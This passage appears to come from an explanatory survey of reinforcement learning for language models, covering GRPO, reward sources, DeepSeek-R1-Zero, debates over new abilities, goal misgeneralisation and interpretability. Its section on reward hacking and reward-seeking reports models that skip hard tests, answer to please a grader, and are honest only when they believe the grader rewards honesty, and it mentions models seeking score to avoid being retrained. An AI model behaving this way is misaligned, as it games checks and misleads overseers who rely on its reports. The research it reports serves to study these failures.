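Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

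| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When few of the answers are right, each right answer is strongly reinforced. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right. It also needs more answers per question than PPO, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but it saves the memory that the second network would take up.

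A correct answer can contain a bad step, and GRPO rewards that step along with the rest. The comparison with wrong answers helps correct this. Suppose a bad step appears in one of the two correct answers and five of the six wrong ones. Its advantages add up to 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so training makes it less likely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) derive the general rule that a step becomes more likely if it is more common among the successes than among the failures. Rejection fine-tuning keeps only the correct answers and trains the model to predict them, so the model would have learned to copy the bad step.

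### Where the reward comes from

In the best-known early successes, the reward came from games. In the 2010s DeepMind trained networks to play Atari video games, using the score as the reward. These networks learned to estimate the return of each action instead of learning a policy directly. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started from random weights and became even stronger.

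No rule can score a letter of condolence or an explanation of inflation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model of people's preferences instead. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022: fine-tune on demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, then run PPO against the reward model. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training fits the scores to the comparisons with

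P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

so a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The judges need not be people. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness scores, another DeepSeek model compared the answers, which produced 66,000 training pairs.

A third source of reward is automatic checking, and training with it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs submitted code on a set of tests. DeepSeek used such checks for reasoning tasks because it found that long training against a reward model led to reward hacking, meaning high scores for answers that were not good. A model can also exploit flaws in a checker, and because the checker tests only the result, a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning earns the full reward.

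### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model using rewards from automatic checks alone, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the right format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

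Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Combining several answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The average answer grew much longer, and the model checked its work and tried other approaches more often. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, which *DeepSeek-R1* calls an "aha moment". Length and checking increased because longer answers and answers that included checking were more often correct, not because either was rewarded directly.

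Still, the pretrained model could already solve about one problem in six before the run began, and later studies found this kind of reflection in models before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of readable demonstrations, a reward for keeping to one language, and a further round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

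### Practice in late 2026

In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) divides training into pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning. Mid-training prepares the model for reinforcement learning using the best web text and worked reasoning, and it overlaps with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning now uses about a million environments (tasks with their own checkers) and can run on more than 10,000 processors for weeks. Some developers train several specialist models this way and then train a single model to imitate them all.

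The balance of computing has shifted accordingly. Lambert cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining fell from 67% of their computing to 7%, while reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates. Lambert also compares the two stages within single models:

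| Model | Pretraining, million GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, million GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 4 |

The change is somewhat smaller when measured in operations rather than GPU-hours. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers one token at a time, which uses less of a processor's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does, so its share of operations is smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

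### How little a reward tells

Pretraining on a 10,000-token text gives the network about 10,000 right answers. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of the same length may earn a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. A more predictable result carries less, about 0.8 bits if the model succeeds a quarter of the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. By this count, the correctness rewards in the whole R1-Zero run carried at most 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte.

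However, the number of bits in the reward does not alone limit what a system can learn. One version of AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch in 4.9 million games, with only a win or a loss as the reward for each. A search through possible moves also gave it a much more detailed target for every position.

In reinforcement learning, the policy also generates its own data. Cross-entropy strongly corrects a model that gives the right token a very low probability. With reward, the model has to choose the token before it can earn anything, so the average slope for a token with probability p is only p(1 − p). When p is 0.001, that is about a thousandth of the slope in prediction. Prediction can therefore teach a model something it would almost never have tried, while reward mostly strengthens what it already tries. But because the model learns from its own attempts, it gets practice on its own mistakes,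 including in situations that no demonstration covers.

### Small changes to the weights

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights in an unusually simple way. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each weight matrix before training from the same matrix afterwards. They split the difference into components with singular value decomposition, kept only the strongest one, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the original model. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input and changes its output along one direction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a component can be described with 8,192 numbers, while the whole change takes 16.8 million.

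Across 13 models and 10 training algorithms, the rebuilt models kept 99.17% of the reasoning performance on average. Cai and colleagues describe this as over 99% of the gains, but their measure divides the rebuilt model's accuracy by the fully trained model's. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a ratio of 0.99 would mean 79.2%, which is still 96% of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning and imitation of a stronger model changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did and needed many more components.

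This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly changes how the model uses what it learned in pretraining. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise finds that the model's representations hardly change and that training is nearly linear, as in the lazy training described earlier. But small changes in the weights can have large effects on behaviour, so neither result rules out new abilities.

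### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers usually approach that question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem on 2% of tries and another on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero. The model becomes far more useful because its average accuracy on a single try rises from 1.5% to 30%. But it can now solve only one of the two problems, so its average pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds, falls from 96% to 50%.

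Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in practice in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models did better with one try, but their base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The base model solved 25 of the hardest problems in one collection, and for 24 of them, at least one answer had valid reasoning. Adding the drift penalty left accuracy on a single try about the same and lowered pass@128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current methods achieve, though they left open whether much larger training runs would exceed it.

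One reply is that pass@256 is a poor test for new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a problem the model solves once in eight tries already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but does narrow the range of answers. They also found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, which hid the gain in the average.

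They also trained a model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these, but their method gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes those answers less likely and others more likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Some problems counted as unsolvable may have been solvable, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

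Artificial tasks give clearer evidence, because researchers can control what the model has seen. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles in which a factory sorts robots. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family in 128 tries. Training it with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards didn't work, as expected from the GRPO table. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and afterwards switched back to pass or fail. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

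Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer on a task where they could inspect every step of its solutions. It learned rules that replace a string of letters with one letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 tries. With reinforcement learning, the model found and came to reuse valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", which combines the two rules. With rejection fine-tuning, it produced many more invalid shortcuts and stopped improving earlier. The researchers found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits.

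### When new combinations appear

The shortcuts were new, but the rules they combined came from pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found the same pattern with functions that alter strings. A model that could already compute f and g learned by reinforcement to compute combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than it had trained on. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. They also found that rewarding the model only for single functions was not enough, so the training problems had to include combinations.

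Other experiments did not repeat this success. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to chain three to five algebra problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, they made no progress, even though they could solve each part. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large improvements on separate mathematical skills, little improvement on combining them, and almost none on problems that required a new strategy.

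Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. On this account, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the base model can carry out each step and whether it ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of tries. If it does both, reinforcement learning makes the solution reliable. If it can carry out the steps but never combines them, it gets no reward to learn from. Some models in Qu's experiments failed to improve for this reason until they were given a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps. If the model can't carry out the steps, it probably needs more ordinary training first.

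Several of these effects appeared together in a chess experiment. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of considering several lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles with every move correct. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed out of the top three. Accuracy on one try therefore rose throughout, while for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell.

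Pretraining still mattered a great deal. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. As total computing increased, the best share to use for reinforcement learning also increased, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. Shen and colleagues found a similar link between pretraining and later gains in a mathematics model with a billion weights.

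The two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to, because making a model more reliable can give it a new ability. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so a researcher who samples 1,024 answers will almost certainly see no success. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but it completed all ten too rarely for the solution to be of practical use. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so "absent from the base model" can only mean too rare to find.

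The evidence best supports the view that reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of skills the model already has, if the model sometimes succeeds or earns partial credit during training. The evidence that it can supply missing skills is much weaker. Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and a narrow set of tasks, so they are weak evidence about the limits of runs with a million environments.

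### Learning after deployment

All this learning normally stops when developers release the model. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, regards that as a basic mistake. "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase," Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, the company the two founded. They argue that the world is far more complicated than any system or simulator, so whatever a system has learned is an approximation that needs constant correction from experience.

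In-context learning lasts only as long as the relevant text remains in the input, and developers train new versions of a model only occasionally, on data they select. A model that makes a mistake will therefore make it again later unless somebody puts a note in its prompt.

The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities. It can also happen during ordinary reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* found that learning hard problems led models to forget easy ones. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with a modified form of backpropagation. A practical advantage of freezing the weights is that people use the same model the developer tested. Oak Lab says it aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning while running on 20 watts.

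## Reward and the goals a network acquires

Reinforcement learning uses reward to change a network's weights. This does not guarantee that the trained network will have reward as its goal, as a player might have the goal of scoring points.

### Reward as a force on the weights

An ordinary policy never receives its reward as input. The training procedure uses the reward only to scale the policy gradient, so the next attempt begins with slightly different weights and no record of the reward. The separation is less clear in some systems. PPO's second network may share layers with the policy, and the decision transformer takes the desired return as part of its input. Still, a policy can earn a high reward without containing any information about reward.

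In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained network usually does not aim at reward. For example, a trainer might reward a cleaning robot by pressing a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. By Turner's definition, the robot is a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses a button press with no cleaning over cleaning with no button press.

The argument is that when an action earns reward, the update strengthens whatever computations led to it. When the robot puts a can in the bin, those computations are mostly about the can, the arm and the bin. Training can strengthen a computation about reward only if it was already active and helped to choose the action, and there is no reason to expect such a computation in a robot that starts from random weights.

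Many different computations earn the same score. If a network is rewarded for binning rubbish and the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours approaching red objects as strongly as it favours binning rubbish or seeking reward. So the fact that training selects for high reward does not show that the network will seek reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on genes.

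If a more capable robot knows what the button does and already aims at a clean room, it can predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and make it less inclined to clean. Its present goal therefore gives it a reason not to press the button.

Theorists have proved that some reinforcement learning methods converge on the policy with the highest return, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every situation many times. A real robot can't do that, and if it never presses the button, it is never reinforced for pressing it.

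The argument's weakest premise is the one about which computations are already active. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original argument overlooked pretraining, which can give a language model computations about reward before reinforcement learning begins. The argument also covers only policy-gradient methods. A system that searches possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward is, by design, much closer to a reward optimiser.

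### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that several goals can earn the same reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles and enemies and ran to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent ignore it much less often.

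Another of their games rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every one made sense. In test levels with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The CoinRun agent did this when it skilfully reached the wrong place, whereas a robot that falls over on ice has lost its competence. As with the shortcut features in the X-ray networks, the cause is that the training data did not separate the intended rule from another one. Unlike those networks, an agent can follow the wrong rule through a long series of effective actions.

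The coin experiment supports Turner's point that one reward can produce different goals. It doesn't test whether an agent will seek reward itself, because a small network trained only on pictures of one game has little chance to learn that a scoring process exists. The word "goal" also goes slightly beyond the evidence, because an agent that aims for the end of the level would behave the same way here as one that moves right and avoids obstacles.

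### Predicting goals from the training history

When a model is trained in stages, an earlier stage may affect the goals that a later one produces. Brown and Young studied this with agents in small mazes. Reaching the goal object in each maze, such as a red cross, gave a reward of 1, and every other move gave a reward of −0.1. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, with 3 million steps for each.

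The researchers then put 108 trained agents in mazes with two objects. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. The agents chose fairly consistently, even though nothing in training determined what they should do with two unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using a method like the one that ranks chess players. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

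Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. Agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and the new one less.

A simple calculation reproduces these effects. Suppose an agent's attraction to an object is the sum of the values it gives to the object's colour and shape. Both values start at 0, and training raises them equally until the attraction to the goal is 4. After training on a red cross, red and cross are each worth 2. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already supplies 2 of the 4, so training adds 1 each to red and diamond.

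| Feature | After the red cross | After the red diamond | If trained only on the red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The agent now has an attraction of 5 to the red cross and 4 to the red diamond, its most recent goal. If the probability of choosing the cross is the sigmoid of the difference, the agent picks it about 73% of the time. Training in the opposite order reverses the preference.

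Brown and Young's own method, latent policy gradients, works in a similar way. It replaces the network with a few numbers that describe an agent's preferences, then simulates how training would change them by gradient ascent on

J = P(agent reaches the goal) + τ × entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and τ sets how imperfectly the simulated agent pursues its goal. The method predicted the real agents' choices well, even on types of training sequence that the researchers had not used to fit it. This is good evidence that training history shapes goals in a regular way. However, these agents had no knowledge of graders, and there were only a dozen possible training goals, each combining a colour and a shape. In a language model, researchers do not know in advance which preferences to include.

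### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Unlike the maze agents, a language model has usually been pretrained on text about reinforcement learning, exams and automatic tests, so it can represent a scoring process before it earns its first reward. If working out what the checker will accept helps it solve a coding task, training strengthens that reasoning. The same reasoning may also help with essays and mathematics, whereas a habit learned from one type of task usually helps only with that type. This is the main reason to think a capable model could come to seek reward, despite Turner's argument.

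Evidence about the goals a network acquires must separate motive from behaviour. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as the behaviour of getting a high score without doing the task in the intended way. For example, a model might mark the difficult tests of its program to be skipped, so that the program seems to pass. Reward-seeking is a motive, in which the model chooses an action because it expects that action to score well with whatever gives the reward.

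Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about its score. A reward-seeking model may also do excellent, honest work if it believes that such work scores best. Their definition of reward-seeking covers models that seek approval for its own sake and those that seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training that would change it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour equally, and considers it far from certain that any will arise.

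Some models reason openly about graders. Højmark and colleagues describe a late training version of a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

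A model's written reasoning about its grader is hard to use as a measure of what drives its actions. The model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning does not always match its final action. It can also reason about being graded and then ignore what the grader rewards.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match. A model may not believe a statement in its prompt about what the grader prefers, so the researchers fine-tuned models on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that presented the preference as an established fact.

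One such belief would not be enough to show that the model is trying to please the grader. Suppose the documents state that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of writing certain loops in Python, and the model starts to use them more. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may instead have concluded that users like them too, or the documents may just have drawn its attention to them.

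So the researchers trained two copies of each model. The first learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions and that another party, such as the user, preferred ordinary for-loops. The second learned the reverse. If f is the use of comprehensions, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party does not) − (rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader does not)

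If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies used them 70% of the time, the gap would be zero. The gap would be negative if the model followed the user's preference more often than the grader's. The other party could also be OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European Union regulation.

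The main test used several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gap between them stayed small and changed much less. So training had not simply made the model more responsive to what any authority wanted.

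The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader preferred. A model could therefore score well on an honesty test simply because it believed the grader was rewarding honesty.

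The researchers checked the method on models with known tendencies. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which agreed with Redwood's judgement that it had learned the hacking less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the party it had been trained to flatter.

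This is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, because the researchers changed a belief and measured the effect of the change. But the evidence comes from one training run, and the released o3 also had safety training. The comparison between early and late versions assumes that the documents changed each version's beliefs to a similar degree. Since the original gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points, a positive gap alone does not mean that reward hacking produced it.

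### Which traits training spreads

Measuring one trait at several stages does not explain why it spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining this. A trait can be any identifiable feature of a model's attempts, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities, which researchers can use to compare explanations.

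The policy gradient gives the simplest example of such a pressure. Suppose a model shows a trait with probability q, and treat showing it as a single choice. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the trait's softmax score is

q(1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose the model reasons about the grader in 20 of 100 attempts, and succeeds in 15 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80. Its success rate is 75% with this trait and 50% without it, so the slope is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04. Training makes the trait more common even though most of the successful attempts lacked it. The trait need not have caused the successes. If the attempts that reason about the grader also tend to be more careful, training can strengthen both.

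Van der Weij and colleagues verified their framework on several reinforcement learning setups and models. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments.

*Physics of RL*, a post on an earlier toy model, explains the idea behind this prediction. It divides attempts at a task into those that use reward-seeking reasoning and those that use a direct method. Each approach can improve only through use, and practice in one environment can help in others.

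A simplified version is enough to show the effect. Let p be the share of attempts that use reward-seeking, and let a and b be the success rates of reward-seeking and the direct method. There are N equally common environments. Reward-seeking carries over completely between them, while each needs its own direct method. Writing p = sigmoid(z) and b = sigmoid(v), gradient ascent on the average reward gives

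dz/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b)
dv/dt = (1 − p)b(1 − b)/N

where t is the total amount of training. The first line is the pressure on a trait from the formula above. The second is divided by N because each direct method gets only a share of the practice.

Suppose reward-seeking has a constant 90% success rate, while each direct method starts at 50%. If reward-seeking starts as 1% of attempts and there is only one environment, the direct method catches up before that share reaches 1.02%. With 59 environments, reward-seeking makes up more than half of all attempts by the time the direct methods catch up. If its share starts at 0.1%, this takes 572 environments, about ten times as many.

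The full toy model has a similar relationship, close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. It also allows reward-seeking to improve and lets direct methods help in similar environments. Simulations with more varied environments gave the same general result, as long as reward-seeking was more skillful on average than the direct methods and carried over at least as well.

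The result depends heavily on those conditions. The toy model assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not help a reward-seeking attempt at the same task. The post calls this assumption unrealistic. The toy model also does not penalize extra reasoning. If a language model must learn to write good code anyway, working out what the grader rewards may add little. One commenter on the post notes that arithmetic carries over between environments even though it is not reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore strengthen general skills of this kind too, and the toy model cannot show which effect will be larger in a real language model.

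The starting share has such a large effect because reward can act only on what a model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motives, arguing that training evaluates only those the model explores. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's state before reinforcement learning strongly influences how it develops. If this is right, developers may have more influence over motives before heavy reinforcement learning than during it.

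### One action, several possible motives

Training on rewards scores a model's attempts, not the computations that produced them. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by their cognitive patterns, the computations that influence their actions. This avoids assuming that a model has desires like a person's. It also clarifies a practical difficulty, which is that two patterns can produce the same action during training but different actions later.

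In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) gives the example of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable. They hope that training will then strengthen instruction-following rather than a general tendency to cheat. But training might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and merely tie it to the kind of environment where the model cheated. Puria argues that researchers cannot yet tell in advance which will happen.

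Removing a model's general knowledge of graders could also make it behave worse. Models that seek high scores tend to follow an automatic grader's criteria to the letter, with little regard for the point of the task. A model that can recognise automatic grading may do this only on graded tasks. Without that knowledge, a model might learn to follow all instructions this literally, including people's requests. Puria considers this possible but not the most likely outcome.

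Researchers can distinguish motives by creating a situation where they lead to different actions. Moving the coin away from the end of the level showed which of the two the agent was trying to reach. Højmark and colleagues set the grader's preferences against the user's to test which one the model was trying to please, and showed that its beliefs about the grader affected what it did. Their test does not distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that seeks a high score to avoid being changed, because both would side with the grader.

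## Why trained networks are hard to understand

Højmark and colleagues had to train copies of a model on invented documents and compare how the copies behaved to find out whom the model was trying to please. OpenAI has all of the model's weights and can record every activation, but nobody knows how to read the answer from those numbers.

### Access and understanding

In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany told a university audience that AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands how they work. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, points out that these are two different claims. A model is a black box to people who use it through a company's website, because they see only the text that goes in and comes out. Anyone who has the weights can look inside, layer by layer, but may still not understand what is there. Henry compares this to research on the worm *C.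 elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why.

Engineers have better access to a neural network than biologists have to the worm. They can record every weight, activation and gradient, change any of them, and run the same input again. They can find out what the network does with a particular input by running it. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, which is too many to run. The gradient doesn't help much in predicting what the network would do with the untested ones, because it doesn't show what a weight is for.

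Understanding a network would mean having a description, much shorter than the list of weights, that predicts what the network does with new inputs and what happens when someone changes part of it. Researchers have such a description for the small transformer that adds modulo 113. They can describe what it computes using five waves and predict what happens when someone removes them. Nobody has a comparable description of a large language model.

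### The argument for opacity

The usual argument that trained networks must be hard to understand has five premises:

- Nobody wrote the weights.
- Training rewards results, not legibility.
- Many different weight settings compute the same function.
- One neuron may have several roles.
- The number of parts is vast.

A network can be understood even though nobody wrote its weights and there are no comments, variable names or author to consult. The weights of the "if x then y else z" network also came from training, and a short paragraph was enough to explain them.

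The premise that training rewards results is also true. The loss depends only on the outputs, so a tidy network and a messy one with the same outputs get the same score, as with the two networks that drew the skull. But tidiness can be a side effect of something else that training rewards. The addition network ended up with a few tidy waves because they needed smaller weights. So this premise shows only that networks aren't guaranteed to be legible, which is a weaker claim than that they will be illegible.

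Many different weight settings can make a network behave identically. This is sometimes harmless, since swapping two hidden units changes their order but not what either one does. A change of coordinates makes the network harder to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that someone could multiply all of a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix M and put M⁻¹ in front of the weights applied to them. The new model would behave identically, but every number in a word's vector would represent something different, so it makes little sense to ask what the seventh number represents.

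An activation function removes most of this freedom. A ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by a quarter turn, we get (1, 1), which the ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The two results differ, so the original axes matter. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. This is why researchers can sensibly ask what a neuron in an MLP layer detects, but not what a single number in the residual stream detects. Even for the neuron, there may be no simple answer.

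Large networks have a vast number of parts. Figures in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) imply that the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, has about 1.3 million neurons. A person who spent ten minutes on each neuron and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 110 years to study them all, and there are nearly 900 billion pairs of neurons. Size alone doesn't settle whether a network can be understood, because physicists can describe a gas without following each molecule, and AI agents can now study neurons in bulk. Size matters most if the parts have little in common or have no clear roles of their own. The most important premise to settle is therefore the remaining one, that one neuron may have several roles.

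### Neurons with several roles

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that Olah and others later tried to reverse engineer. The neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the traditional interpretation that cats and cars share no property that would explain this.

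Such neurons make circuits hard to follow. If a neuron responded only to cats, researchers could trace which later neurons use that information. If it also responds to cars, its activation alone doesn't show which of the two is present. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to the original project. It reports that sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features that don't line up with single neurons, could split some of these neurons into simpler parts.

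*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several features, from superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons encode two features along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only as many features as dimensions and the directions are at right angles, so measuring along them separates the features perfectly. In superposition, no choice of directions can separate all the features perfectly.

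### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed how superposition can arise by training very small networks on artificial data. Each input is a list of features x, which the network squeezes into a shorter list h and then tries to recover:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The transpose of W reads the features back out, and b is a bias. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by feature importance.

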